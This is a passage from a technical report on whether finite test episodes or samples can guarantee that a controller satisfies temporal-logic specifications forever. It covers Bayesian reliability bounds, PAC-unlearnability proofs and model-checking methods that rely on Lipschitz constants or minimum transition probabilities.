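Under this assumption, 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps amount to a million independent chances to leave. If no exit occurs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in a million on r. If r equals that bound, a run of 10,000 steps stays safe with probability about 0.97, and a run of a million steps with probability about 0.05.

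Predictions about "forever" are another matter. If r is zero, the satisfaction probability is 1. If r is above zero, however small, (1 − r)ᴹ approaches 0 as M grows, so the satisfaction probability is 0. A constant risk allows no value in between. The tester would have to know whether r is exactly zero, and a million safe steps do not settle that. With a risk of one in a million, the probability of seeing no exit in a million steps is about 0.37, so more than a third of such test campaigns would find nothing wrong with a controller whose every run ends outside the safe set, apart from a set of runs with probability zero. (Persistent noise can make r positive for every possible controller, and then permanent invariance is impossible.)

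Whether a pass rate is a good estimate of the satisfaction probability depends on the risk after the episodes end, which they do not measure. In the drift example, the risk is zero through step 1,111 and then jumps to 1. Risk can also fall over time. If the state has no chance of leaving at step 1 and leaves at each later step t with probability 1/t², the probability of staying safe through step N is (N + 1)/(2N). That is 0.5005 after 1,000 steps and 0.5 over an infinite run, so the pass probability at 1,000 steps is almost exactly the satisfaction probability.

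A tester needs the risk to be constant, or at least not to rise after step N, to apply a per-step bound to later steps, quote a mean time to failure, or substitute a thousand short episodes for one long run. This condition is not needed to predict the results of new N-step episodes from the same starting states, or for the upper bound that p_N sets for invariance. If the system is reset to those starting states every N steps, each period of use is another episode. For example, the drifting system would never leave the safe set if it were reset to 0 every 1,000 steps.

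Estimates can extend beyond the horizon without assuming a constant risk if the system is a finite Markov chain whose smallest nonzero transition probability is known. Under these assumptions, *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) uses simulations to estimate the probability that an infinite run satisfies a property.

### The probability that the controller is correct

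People who ask how likely a controller is to stay safe forever often want to know how strongly they should believe that it will. To answer this with Bayesian statistics, an observer starts with a *prior*, their degrees of belief before the test, and uses the results to update it to a *posterior*.

Suppose the observer considers only two hypotheses, that the risk is zero or that it is one in a million at every step, and gives each a prior probability of 0.5. Then a million steps go by without an exit. The first hypothesis gave this result a probability of 1, and the second gave it 0.37. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of zero risk is

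(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.37) ≈ 0.73.

So a million safe steps have raised the observer's belief that the controller is perfectly safe from 0.5 to only 0.73. This figure measures the observer's uncertainty about whether the satisfaction probability is 1 or 0, not the fraction of runs that will stay safe forever.

Three million safe steps would bring the posterior probability of zero risk to 0.95, but this figure depends on the alternative the observer considers. If the alternative is a risk of one in a billion per step, a million safe steps raise the probability of zero risk only from 0.5 to 0.50025, and a billion raise it to 0.73.

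Priors that look neutral do not remove the difficulty. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses a uniform prior, which gives equal belief to every failure probability between 0 and 1, so after 1,000 passes and no failures its estimate is 1/1,002, or about 0.1 per cent per episode. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives about half that. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, note that such "noninformative" priors can lead to conflicting advice when no event has occurred, and recommend building existing knowledge into the prior. Both the uniform and Jeffreys priors also spread belief smoothly over all values, so they give zero probability to a failure rate of exactly zero, and no number of passes can raise that probability.

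Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, the article they later looked back on, show what follows when the failure rate is constant. For an observer who starts with a prior meant to represent complete ignorance, and who has seen a period t₀ without failure, the probability of a further period t without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The chance of surviving another period as long as the one already observed is therefore 50%. To conclude that the median time to failure is a billion hours, an observer must first watch the system run without failure for a billion hours, more than 100,000 years. The formula approaches zero as t grows, so after any finite test this observer assigns zero probability to the system never failing.

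To get anything else, the observer must start with some belief in perfection. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, call the probability that a program has no relevant faults p_nf. If the program does have faults, they suppose that it fails on each use with some probability f. The probability of surviving n independent uses is then

p_nf + (1 − p_nf)(1 − f)ⁿ.

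The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, leaving only p_nf. In the example with a million safe steps, the probability of another million safe steps is 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.37 ≈ 0.83, and over much longer periods it approaches 0.73. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) reaches a similar result for an assessor who can state only part of a prior. For a very large number of future uses, the guaranteed confidence falls to the smallest posterior probability of fault-freeness that the assessor's beliefs allow. If the tests included any failures, it falls to zero.

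Rushby and colleagues would estimate p_nf from the checks that precede testing, such as reviews of the requirements and the code. An aircraft type may make only about 1,000 test flights, but 100 million or more flights over its lifetime. Rushby and colleagues therefore suggest claiming safety for only the first six months or so and extending the claim as experience accumulates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version of this for self-driving cars, in which the claim covers a finite "confidence horizon".

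When controllers are tested in episodes, the choice of hypotheses can matter more than the probabilities assigned to them. Suppose the observer gives equal prior probability to a controller that stays safe forever and to one that drifts out of the safe set at step 1,112. Both pass every 1,000-step episode from 0 with probability 1, so the posterior for each stays at 0.5 however many such episodes the observer sees.

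## The view that finite data alone give no guarantee

Several theorists have reached a more pessimistic result than van der Velden's. Without prior knowledge of the system, finite data cannot guarantee even his "likelihood", if that means the satisfaction probability. This holds both for evaluating a fixed controller and for learning a new one.

### Two chains that look alike

Two Markov chains, *sealed* and *leaky*, are each the closed loop of a fixed controller. Both start in a safe state. The sealed chain stays there forever, while the leaky chain moves to an unsafe state with probability p at each step. As in the earlier example of constant risk, the satisfaction probability is 1 for the sealed chain and 0 for the leaky one, for any p > 0.

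If p is 0.000001, the probability that 100,000 observed steps of the leaky chain contain no exit is 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905. When no exit occurs, the data are exactly what the sealed chain would produce.

Suppose a procedure takes 100,000 steps of data and returns a lower bound on the satisfaction probability that is correct at least 95 per cent of the time, whatever the chain. For the leaky chain the only correct lower bound is 0, so the procedure may return a higher number in at most 5 per cent of tests. Since 90.5 per cent of those tests contain no exit, the procedure must return 0 at least 94 per cent of the time when it receives data without an exit. The sealed chain produces only such data, so the procedure must return 0 equally often for the sealed chain, whose controller never fails, although 0 is a correct lower bound for every controller.

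More data do not help, because for any number of steps N there is a leaky chain with p far below 1/N. The argument also applies to chains more complex than the sealed one. Any finite chain can be changed so that, at every step from a safe state, the system goes to an unsafe state with probability p and otherwise moves as before. The changed chain eventually leaves the safe set with probability 1, but N steps of data look the same as before with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ. For invariance, finite data alone therefore never support a useful lower bound on the satisfaction probability. They can still support an upper bound, because the satisfaction probability is at most the N-step pass probability.

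For reachability, the hidden transition has the opposite effect. Daca and colleagues describe a chain in which half of the runs reach the target state and the others appear to alternate forever between two other states. An unseen transition from one of those two states to the target would raise the satisfaction probability from 0.5 to 1, and it could be rare enough to escape any given amount of observation. Their survey of statistical methods for Markov chains lists several that need no information about the chain when the property has a time limit, but none when it has no limit. The first method proposed for properties without a limit turned out to be incorrect. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) write in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* that properties without a time limit "cannot be analyzed without any information on the system".

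### What a learning algorithm would have to promise

Judging a controller and learning one are different tasks, so the two chains do not show whether learning is possible. If the system had only one possible input, for example, every algorithm would find the best controller immediately, but its satisfaction probability would still be unknown.

The usual standard for a learning guarantee is *probably approximately correct*, or PAC, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a permitted failure rate δ. The algorithm then draws N samples, each showing one transition of the system, and returns a controller. With probability at least 1 − δ, the controller's probability of satisfying the formula must be within ε of the highest possible. N may depend on ε, δ, the formula, and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the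 algorithm does not know them.

Yang and colleagues call a formula PAC-learnable if a single algorithm can give this guarantee in every finite Markov decision process, with an N that grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. They prove that a formula of linear temporal logic is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether it holds. Invariance and both forms of reach-and-stay are not finitary, so they are not PAC-learnable.

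In the theorem, the algorithm can start the simulator from any state and try any action there, instead of following a run from the beginning. The controller it returns can remember the whole history of the run. The negative result therefore does not come from a poor choice of starting states or too simple a controller.

### Two mirrored decision processes

The proof starts from two small decision processes. Each has a start state, a goal and a trap, and the system cannot leave the goal or the trap once it enters. In the start state, the controller presses either a red or a blue button. With probability p, the system leaves the start state for a destination that depends on the button. Otherwise it stays there and the controller presses again.

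| | Red leads to | Blue leads to | Best controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process R | the goal | the trap | always press red |
| Process B | the trap | the goal | always press blue |

The best controller reaches the goal with probability 1 in either process. Because the system cannot leave the goal, reaching it also satisfies both forms of reach-and-stay. If the safe set contains only the start state and the goal, the same controller satisfies invariance with probability 1. So the same pair of processes can be used for all the specifications discussed so far.

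A sample in which the system stays in the start state is no evidence of which process produced it, because both buttons do nothing equally often in both processes. If all N samples are like this, they give the algorithm no basis for choosing between red and blue.

Yang and colleagues turn this into a lemma by comparing how a single controller performs in the two processes. At each press, the system leaves the start state with probability p, whichever button the controller chooses and whichever process it is in, so it eventually leaves with probability 1. The button the controller pressed at that moment leads to the goal in one process and to the trap in the other, so the controller's two satisfaction probabilities add up to 1. A controller that always presses red satisfies the specification with probability 1 in process R and 0 in process B, and one that tosses a coin satisfies it with probability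 0.5 in each.

If ε is below 0.5, no controller can be within ε of the best in both process R and process B. When the data contain no exit, the algorithm chooses its controller in the same way in both processes, so its chances of choosing a near-optimal controller in R and in B add up to at most 1. At least one of those chances is therefore at most one half.

The rest is a short calculation. All N samples miss the exit with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ, and in that case the algorithm fails at least half of the time in one of the processes. Its failure rate there is at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. To keep the failure rate at or below δ, it needs (1 − p)ᴺ ≤ 2δ, which gives

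N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1 and p = 0.001, the bound is about 1,609 samples. With that many, the algorithm sees no exit with probability 0.2 and then guesses wrongly half of the time, so it fails in 10 per cent of cases. For small p the bound is close to 1.6/p, so for p = 0.000001 it is about 1.6 million samples.

No fixed N can satisfy this inequality for every p. For example, a million samples are not always enough for a three-state system with two actions. At p = 0.00000001, a million samples miss the exit with probability 0.99, and the algorithm fails at least 49 per cent of the time in one of the two processes. Raising the tolerance ε from 0.01 to 0.49 does not change the bound, because always choosing the wrong action satisfies the specification with probability 0.

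### From one formula to all the others

To extend the bound to every formula that is not finitary, Yang and colleagues look for *uncommittable* runs. Such a run eventually repeats the same loop forever, but after any number of passes through the loop, the system could still leave it in some fixed way that reverses the verdict. Each specification in this report has an uncommittable run.

| Specification | Loop | Verdict if the loop lasts forever | Departure that reverses it |
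|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | outside the goal set | violated | enter the goal set once |
| Invariance | inside the safe set | satisfied | leave the safe set once |
| Reach-and-stay, first-entry form | inside the goal set | satisfied | leave the goal set once |
| Reach-and-stay, eventual form | inside the goal set | satisfied | leave the goal set for good |

An uncommittable run can be used to build a new pair of mirrored processes. A chain of states that takes the system through the loop replaces the start state. At the end of each pass, the controller presses red or blue. With probability 1 − p the loop starts again, and with probability p the system leaves for one of two regions. The run satisfies the formula in one region and violates it in the other. For invariance, the satisfying region continues the safe loop under different state names, and the violating region begins with an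 unsafe state. Satisfying the formula is the same as reaching the satisfying region, so the earlier bound applies unchanged.

It remains to show that every non-finitary formula has an uncommittable run. The proof translates the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a run step by step. A cycle in the automaton is *accepting* if a run that stays in it forever satisfies the formula, and *rejecting* otherwise. If no accepting cycle has a path to a rejecting one, then a run that reaches an accepting cycle is certain to satisfy the formula, so a finite prefix can confirm it and the formula belongs to the guarantee class. A formula outside that class therefore has an accepting cycle with a path to a rejecting one, and this yields an uncommittable run. The same argument with the two kinds of cycle exchanged covers formulas outside the safety class. These two cases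 cover every non-finitary formula, because a formula in both classes is finitary.

The converse, that finitary formulas are learnable, relies on existing PAC algorithms for rewards over a fixed number of steps, since a finitary formula needs only the pass-or-fail reward described earlier. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *On the Learnability of General Reinforcement-learning Objectives*, Yang (2025) gives the example of a robot that must reach a flag within 15 steps without stepping on water. Without the 15-step limit, the task is no longer learnable in this sense.

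Overlooking a rare transition causes little error when the horizon is fixed. A transition with probability p at each step occurs within H steps with probability at most Hp. If p is 0.000001 and H is 1,000, overlooking it changes the satisfaction probability by no more than 0.001. Over an infinite run, the same oversight can change that probability from 1 to 0.

Yang's thesis generalises this contrast to objectives that are not formulas. It proves that an objective is PAC-learnable if it is computable and *continuous*, which here means that for any tolerance, some finite number of steps fixes the value of every run to within that tolerance. A total reward in which later steps count less and less is continuous, but the value of G *safe* is not, because a single unsafe state, however late, changes it from 1 to 0.

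### How existing algorithms behave

Yang and colleagues also tested whether algorithms used in practice need more samples when p is smaller. They built 15 algorithms by combining five published ways of turning a formula into rewards with three standard learning rules, and ran each on two tasks. One task was to reach the goal in a mirrored process like those above. The other was to reach a goal cell on a grid where some cells trap the robot permanently and the others may hold it in place for a step.

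For the mirrored process, they used five values of p from 0.1 to 0.001 and 21 sample sizes from 10 to 100,000. A trial counted as a success if the learned controller's satisfaction probability was within ε = 0.1 of the best. They repeated each combination until the standard deviation of the estimated success rate was at most 0.01.

For each p, the success rate rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as the number of samples grows, and the rise comes later when p is smaller. The team reports that the number of samples needed for a 90 per cent success rate "grows exponentially" as p falls, and that the other algorithms and the grid task lead to the same conclusion. But the five values of p form a geometric series, so even a quantity proportional to 1/p grows exponentially from one value to the next. The lower bound also grows only in proportion to 1/p.

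The theorem that no algorithm succeeds does not depend on the experiment, which tested only 15 algorithms. The experiment shows that the dependence on p appears at ordinary values of p, not only at one in a million. Each algorithm reliably found a near-optimal controller once it had enough samples. But a user who does not know p cannot tell which curve applies, so 10,000 samples might be far more than enough or far too few.

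### The concurrent result for safety specifications

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) independently proved a similar result at about the same time. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, they show that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of safety specifications, by which they mean only invariance specifications.

Their example amounts to a system with two safe rooms. The system starts in the front room, and at each step the controller can stay there or move to the back room, from which it cannot return. One of the rooms has a flaw that sends the system to an unsafe state with a small probability x at each step. The best controller stays in front forever if the back room has the flaw, and moves at once if the front room has it. Each controller satisfies the specification with probability 1 in the version of the system it is best for and probability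 0 in the other.

Alur and colleagues use a slightly different form of the PAC promise. Their algorithm outputs a new controller after every sample, and with high probability at most N of these controllers are worse than ε-optimal. A majority of the first 2N + 1 controllers must therefore be near-optimal. If x is small enough, the first 2N + 1 samples probably contain no trace of the flaw. The algorithm then behaves as if neither room had the flaw, so the same majority would have to be near-optimal in both versions, which is impossible when ε is below 0.5.

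As a statement about temporal logic, the result of Alur and colleagues is weaker than the theorem of Yang and colleagues. It gives one safety specification on which an algorithm fails, and so shows that the algorithm cannot cover the whole class. Yang and colleagues construct a counterexample for each non-finitary formula, so they can separate learnable from unlearnable formulas exactly. Alur and colleagues also consider only algorithms that follow runs from the starting state. Their proof for safety specifications does not extend to reach-and-stay as it stands, though they note that a modified version works for reachability. The difference between the two results matters little for invariance alone.

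Their definition allows N to be any function of the permitted quantities, whereas Yang and colleagues require a polynomial. In this respect, it is harder to prove that no algorithm meets their definition. The theorem rules out even algorithms with an enormous but finite N, because the bound log(2δ)/log(1 − p) grows without limit as p approaches 0. Jothimurugan and colleagues, including Alur, stress the same point in their tutorial.

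Alur and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a lack of *robustness*. An objective is robust if a controller that is optimal for a sufficiently accurate model of the system is also nearly optimal for the system itself. Finite data always leave small errors in the estimated transition probabilities. For a robust objective, these errors barely reduce the controller's performance, but in the two-room example, an error of any size about which room has the flaw makes the controller fail completely. Alur and colleagues conclude that PAC algorithms cannot exist for long-run average rewards either, so the problem is not limited to logical objectives.

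### How far the claim reaches

The theorem concerns the worst case over all environments. For any number of samples, there is an environment in which that number is too small. It does not follow that there is a single environment in which no number is enough. In each mirrored process, p is above zero, so an algorithm that keeps sampling will eventually observe an exit and can then identify the right button, although how long this will take cannot be bounded in advance. A perfectly safe controller is harder to judge in this respect, because no exit ever occurs to settle the question, and the absence of one never proves that the controller is safe.

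The worst cases also depend on requiring the specification to hold literally forever. An exit that is too rare to appear in N samples will usually take much longer than N steps to occur. Suppose that the probability p of an exit at each step is one in a trillion and that a machine will run for a billion steps in its lifetime. The chance of an exit in that time is about 0.001. The theorem still applies to the infinite specification, but a risk that small may not matter to the machine's owner.

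The proof also does not describe every way in which finite episodes can mislead. In the earlier drift example, the fault lay in states that the episodes never reached, and other starting states would have revealed it. The mirrored processes have no such unvisited region. Their only hidden feature is a rare transition from a state that the algorithm can sample any number of times, so choosing better starting states cannot remove the difficulty.

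Alur and colleagues acknowledge a gap between this theory and practice, since algorithms for temporal-logic specifications have worked well in experiments, even on systems with continuous states. They suggest that realistic systems may have structure that makes learning possible. That seems plausible, since few engineers work with systems that an adversary designed with their sample size in mind. But success in experiments does not provide the missing guarantee, because experimenters who don't know the transition probabilities also judge success from finite data.

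One response is to offer a weaker guarantee. Yang and colleagues cite the algorithm of Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, which runs for as long as the user allows and then returns a controller and whatever ε it can support. The returned ε may be 1, which permits any satisfaction probability.

The theorem does not settle what someone can guarantee about a system they already know something about. Suppose an engineer knows that p is at least 0.001 in the mirrored processes. An algorithm can then sample the start state 1,609 times, choose the right button if it sees an exit, and toss a coin if it does not. It will fail at most 10 per cent of the time, so 1,609 samples, which was only a lower bound before, is now also enough.

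## The view that facts about the system make finite data enough

Facts other than a known lower bound on a transition probability can also make finite data enough, and some of them remove the risk of error. The strongest of these facts is that the closed loop is deterministic and has finitely many states, all of which the tester can observe.

### A state that repeats

In a deterministic closed loop, each state has only one successor. If a run is in the same state at steps i and j, it will repeat the steps between them forever and never reach a new state after step j. An episode of M steps records a state M + 1 times, so a system with only M states must repeat one of them. A single episode of M steps is therefore enough to decide whether the specification holds from its starting state.

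Suppose a machine has ten states and an episode passes through states 7, 3, 8, 5, 9 and 5. From then on, the run will alternate between 5 and 9, so it satisfies invariance if all five visited states are safe. If the goal set consists of 5 and 9, the run enters it at step 3 and never leaves, which satisfies both forms of reach-and-stay. If the goal set also contains 3, the run enters it at step 1 and leaves at step 2, so it satisfies only the eventual form.

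These verdicts are certain, but they cover only runs that start on the observed path. They also depend on observing the full state, which includes speeds, timers and any memory in the controller. For example, a pendulum that passes the same angle twice at different speeds has not repeated its state.

A simulated cart and pole also has finitely many states, because a computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. But four 64-bit numbers allow up to 2²⁵⁶ combinations, or about 10⁷⁷, so a tester cannot count on seeing a repeat. If the simulation does return to exactly the same numbers, this proves that it would stay safe forever, but not that a real pole would, because the simulator only approximates the real pole's motion.

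Rounding more coarsely produces repeats sooner, but a repeated cell proves nothing by itself. COSYNNC's rounding gives all states in the same grid cell the same input, but those states can still move to different places. Under the earlier controller, for example, the state drifts upwards from 0 by 0.0009 per step. On a grid with cells 0.01 wide, it is still in the cell around 0 after one step, which looks like a repeat. It leaves that cell at step 6 and the safe set at step 1,112.

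### Completeness thresholds

*Bounded model checking*, which Biere and colleagues introduced in 1999, also uses finite paths to prove properties of infinite runs. Given a full description of a system's transitions, a solver searches for a path of at most k steps that violates the specification. *Bounded Model Checking of Max-Plus Linear Systems via Predicate Abstractions* (2019) defines k as a *completeness threshold* if finding no such path proves that runs of every length satisfy the specification.

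For invariance, the system's *diameter* is a completeness threshold. The diameter is the most steps that a shortest path between two states can take, so if the system can reach an unsafe state, it can do so within that many steps. For reachability, the threshold is the *recurrence diameter*, the length of the longest path that visits no state twice. This is because a run in a finite system can avoid the goal forever only by repeating states.

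In a building with five rooms, each connected to all the others, the diameter is 1 but the recurrence diameter is 4. *Cost Optimal Planning as Satisfiability* (2021) notes that the recurrence diameter can be exponentially larger than the diameter and is NP-hard to compute even when the whole graph is available. For other formulas, according to *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking*, Clarke and colleagues obtain a threshold from the recurrence diameter of a system that combines the original with an automaton for the negated formula.

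If the closed loop is deterministic, the tester does not have to compute any of this. Each starting state leads to only one path, and an episode is long enough once a state repeats.

When a system behaves randomly, sampling episodes longer than the threshold cannot replace the solver's search, because the threshold is a sufficient path length only if the search covers every path of that length. The leaky chain from the impossibility argument has two states and a diameter of 1. A solver that has the chain's description finds the exit in one step, but if the exit has a probability of one in a million at each step, 100,000 sampled steps will probably miss it.

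### Invariant sets from data and a Lipschitz constant

A grid cell would be more useful if the tester knew a *Lipschitz constant* L for the closed loop. Two states a distance d apart are then at most L × d apart one step later, so an observed step from one state limits where all nearby states can go.

Suppose the state is a single number, L is at most 0.5, and the tester has observed one step, from 0 to 0. Every state between −1 and 1 is within distance 1 of 0, so its successor is within 0.5 of 0. A run that starts in this interval therefore never leaves it, and the single observed step proves invariance. If the tester knows only that L is at most 1.5, that step is not enough, but a step from 0.5 to 0.25 and another from −0.5 to −0.25 are enough together. The first shows that every state from 0 to 1 has a successor between −0.5 and 1, and the second shows that every state from −1 to 0 has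 a successor between −1 and 0.5.

Strong, Kashani and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing provably invariant sets via stochastically sampled data*, turn this reasoning into an algorithm. Its inputs are an upper bound on L and any collection of noise-free observed steps from a deterministic system. It starts with the whole allowed region as the candidate set and divides it into cubes. For each cube, it finds the nearest sampled state and uses the bound to calculate a region that must contain all the cube's successors.

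- If that region lies inside the candidate set, the cube stays in the set.
- If it lies entirely outside, the algorithm removes the cube.
- If it lies partly outside, the algorithm splits the cube into smaller ones, or removes it if it is already at the minimum size.

The process repeats until nothing changes. No step can then leave the remaining set, so every run that starts there stays there.

This conclusion is certain if the bound on L is correct. The algorithm may still return the empty set when the data are sparse or L is large, so an empty set does not prove that the controller is unsafe. For the drifting controller, it returns the empty set no matter how many steps it gets, because the drift moves every state to the right and the successors of the rightmost cube always lie partly outside the candidate set. The thousand passed episodes did not reveal this, although their individual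 steps contained the necessary information.

Strong and colleagues tested the algorithm on two systems with two state variables each. For a nonlinear system with a Lipschitz constant of about 5.7 and an allowed region of area 4, the largest invariant set it found had an area of 3.286, using 10,000 random samples. An earlier version of the method, which chooses its own sample points, found a set of area 3.467 using 2,178 samples. Random samples leave gaps, as do samples from episodes that keep following the same path.

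The team also calculated how many random samples would be enough, in the worst case, to find a non-empty set with a chosen probability, provided that a suitable set exists and the smallest cubes are fine enough. With a smallest cube radius of 0.01, the formula gives about 540,000 samples for a 95 per cent chance in the nonlinear example. For four variables, as in the cart and pole, each ranging from −1 to 1, it would give about 39 billion.

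An invariant set inside the goal set also helps verify reach-and-stay. Once an episode enters such a set, the rest of the run stays in the goal set, so the run satisfies the eventual form. It also satisfies the first-entry form if the state has not left the goal set since first entering it.

Some controllers have no Lipschitz constant, though. COSYNNC's controller chooses from a finite list of inputs, so the input can jump at the border between two grid cells. Two states on opposite sides of the border may then end up far apart after one step, however close together they started.

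Kiani and Lagoa (2025), in *Robust Data-Driven Invariant Sets for Nonlinear Systems*, extend data-driven invariant sets to systems with persistent, bounded noise. They construct the set of all dynamics that could have produced the noisy measurements, then look for a region that is invariant under every one of them. The result is again certain if the assumptions hold. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) also combines trajectories with a known Lipschitz constant, but its safe sets cover only a chosen time horizon, so they do not establish invariance for all time.

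### Bottom components and the minimum transition probability

In a system with random transitions, a repeated state no longer determines the rest of the run. The sealed and leaky chains both return to their safe state repeatedly, but only the sealed chain stays there forever. The tester instead has to find a set of states that the system cannot leave.

A *bottom strongly connected component*, or bottom component, is a set of states that the system cannot leave and in which it can get from any state to any other. A run of a finite Markov chain enters a bottom component with probability 1, a standard result that *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (2026) restates. The run then visits every state in the component infinitely often, again with probability 1.

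Once a run is in a bottom component, the tester can tell from the component and the path to it whether the run satisfies the specification. The run satisfies the eventual form of reach-and-stay, with probability 1, exactly when the whole component lies in the goal set. It satisfies invariance if neither the path nor the component contains an unsafe state. For the first-entry form, an automaton can record whether the state has entered and left the goal set. The same approach works for every formula of linear temporal logic.

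A set of states can look like a bottom component and still have a rare exit. Daca and colleagues solve this problem with p_min, a lower bound on every nonzero transition probability in the chain. Their algorithm does not need the number of states or the graph that connects them.

1. Simulate a run, recording the states and transitions that occur.
2. Look for a *candidate*, a set of states that appears to be a bottom component according to the transitions observed so far. On the path s, t, u, t, t, u, t, u, the candidate is the set of t and u.
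3. Count how many times the run moves on from each state in the candidate, starting when the set becomes the candidate. If the run leaves the set or adds a state to it, wait for the next candidate and start a new count.
4. When the count for every state reaches a required number k, treat the candidate as a bottom component, stop the run and decide whether it satisfies the specification.
5. Repeat with new runs, and use a statistical test to compare the satisfaction probability with a chosen threshold.

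Counting visits bounds the probability that the run has missed an exit from the candidate. Any exit starts from one of the candidate's states and has a probability of at least p_min at each visit to that state, so the probability of missing it in k visits is at most (1 − p_min)ᵏ. If p_min is 0.01, the probability of missing an exit through 688 visits is at most 0.99⁶⁸⁸, or just under 0.001. The run must visit every state in the candidate that many times, because the exit could start from any of them.

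A run may have several false candidates before it reaches a real bottom component, and each is another opportunity for error. The algorithm therefore requires more visits for each new candidate. For the i-th candidate, the required number is

kᵢ = (i + log₂(1/δ)) / log₂(1/(1 − p_min)),

where δ is the permitted probability of error for the run. This limits the error for the i-th candidate to δ/2ⁱ, and these limits add up to δ, however many candidates there are. With p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the first candidate needs 757 visits to each state and the tenth needs 1,377.

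A tester who knows that p_min is 0.01 can therefore classify a run of the sealed chain after fewer than 800 safe steps. Without that knowledge, no number of steps would be enough. The classification of each run and the final test both have a bounded probability of error, and a favourable result shows only that the satisfaction probability is probably above a value slightly below the threshold.

p_min has to come from outside the data. Daca and colleagues note that it can come from knowledge of the field, such as limits on chemical reaction rates, or from a written description of the model.

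### Experiments and earlier methods

Daca and colleagues compared their algorithm with the numerical method in PRISM, a program for verifying probabilistic models. The numerical method works from a full description of the chain. Most of the test models represented communication protocols and distributed algorithms. Each test had a limit of 15 minutes.

| Model | States | Specification | New algorithm | Numerical method |
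|---|---|---|---|---|
| eql(20,20) | about 1,700 trillion | reachability | 31 seconds | over the limit |
| crowds(8,20) | 68 million | form F G | 9 seconds | over the limit |
| brp(10K,10K) | over 40 million | form F G | 90 seconds | over the limit |
| Chain ending in rings of 500 states | 6,002 | reachability | 431 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| Artificial chain | 41 | reachability | over the limit | 2 seconds |

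In the first three models, the total number of states hardly matters because every bottom component is a single state. In the ring model, a run has to go round a ring of 500 states many times to visit each state often enough, and the average run took about 178,000 steps. The 41-state chain is difficult because its runs take about 2.2 million steps on average to reach the bottom component. The algorithm therefore works best when runs soon reach small bottom components. In the worst case, the expected running time grows exponentially with the size of the component.

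Earlier methods for specifications without a time limit needed more information or gave weaker guarantees. Arora and Rao (2019) review them in *The Bouquet Algorithm for Model Checking Unbounded Until*. Sen and colleagues (2005) gave every simulated run a small probability of stopping at each step, an approach that Legay and Delahaye called extremely slow. Younes and colleagues (2010) based the stopping probability on the second-largest eigenvalue of the chain's transition matrix, which measures how quickly the chain settles down. According to Daca and colleagues, computing this eigenvalue is as hard as the original verification problem. Guessing the stopping probability can produce a wrong answer, as it did when Daca and colleagues tried one in 1,000 on the 41-state chain.

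Younes and colleagues proposed a second method that uses the chain's full graph. Brázdil and colleagues (2014) calculate a sufficient length for each run from p_min and the number of states, but that length grows exponentially with the number of states. Daca and colleagues avoid this by using each run's history to decide when it can stop.

### A verdict on a single run

Someone watching one machine may want to know whether its current run will satisfy the specification. A three-valued monitor for F G *goal* outputs "inconclusive" forever. Fischer (2025), in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, shows that a more useful monitor is possible when p_min is known.

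Fischer's monitor uses the simplest chain that could explain the run, which contains only the states and transitions observed so far. In this chain, the probability that the run will satisfy the formula is always 0 or 1, and the monitor reports "false" for 0 and "true" for 1. It gives no verdict if the current state is new and the formula is still undecided. For F G *goal*, it reports "true" if the current candidate lies entirely in the goal set.

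The monitor also gives a confidence score of

(1 / (1 − p_min))ᵐ,

where m is the number of times the run has moved on from the least-visited state in the candidate. With p_min = 0.01 and m = 688, the score is about 1,000. This means that the simplest chain makes the observed run at least 1,000 times as probable as any chain in which the verdict could be wrong. Like a confidence level, the score is not the probability that the verdict is correct.

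With probability 1, the verdict eventually becomes correct and stays correct, while the score grows without limit. Fischer also shows that without a known p_min, one can give the simplest chain an exit with arbitrarily small probability, so the score never rises above 1, however long the run.

### How long an episode has to be

Daca and colleagues let each run continue until the evidence is sufficient. To use a fixed horizon instead, a tester has to know how long a run must be to show its long-term behaviour. For this purpose, Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, define the *ε-recurrence time* of a Markov chain as the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of length T from the starting state visits every state in some bottom component at least twice.

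If the horizon is T, the tester can treat the apparent bottom component at the end of each episode as the real one, and will be wrong in at most a fraction ε of episodes. For ε = 0.05, 738 of these finite episodes are enough to estimate, to within 0.1 and with 95 per cent confidence, the probability that an infinite run satisfies the specification.

In the earlier example of gambling and waiting, episodes of 500 steps led the learner to choose gambling. The ε-recurrence time of the waiter's chain is about 3,000 steps for ε = 0.05. In episodes of that length, the waiter reaches the goal about 95 per cent of the time and the gambler only half the time, so waiting, the right controller, scores higher.

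### Learning with more information

For learning, the added fact has to cover every controller the algorithm might try. Perez and colleagues review several such facts. Fu and Topcu (2014) gave a PAC algorithm for temporal logic that requires the system's graph, meaning which transitions have nonzero probability. Knowing the graph would solve the mirrored processes without any samples, because it shows which button leads to the goal. If both buttons could lead to either place, the learner would still have to observe enough exits to compare them. Brázdil and colleagues use p_min for learning as well. Their algorithm has PAC guarantees for reachability without a time limit, and they describe how to extend it to temporal logic.

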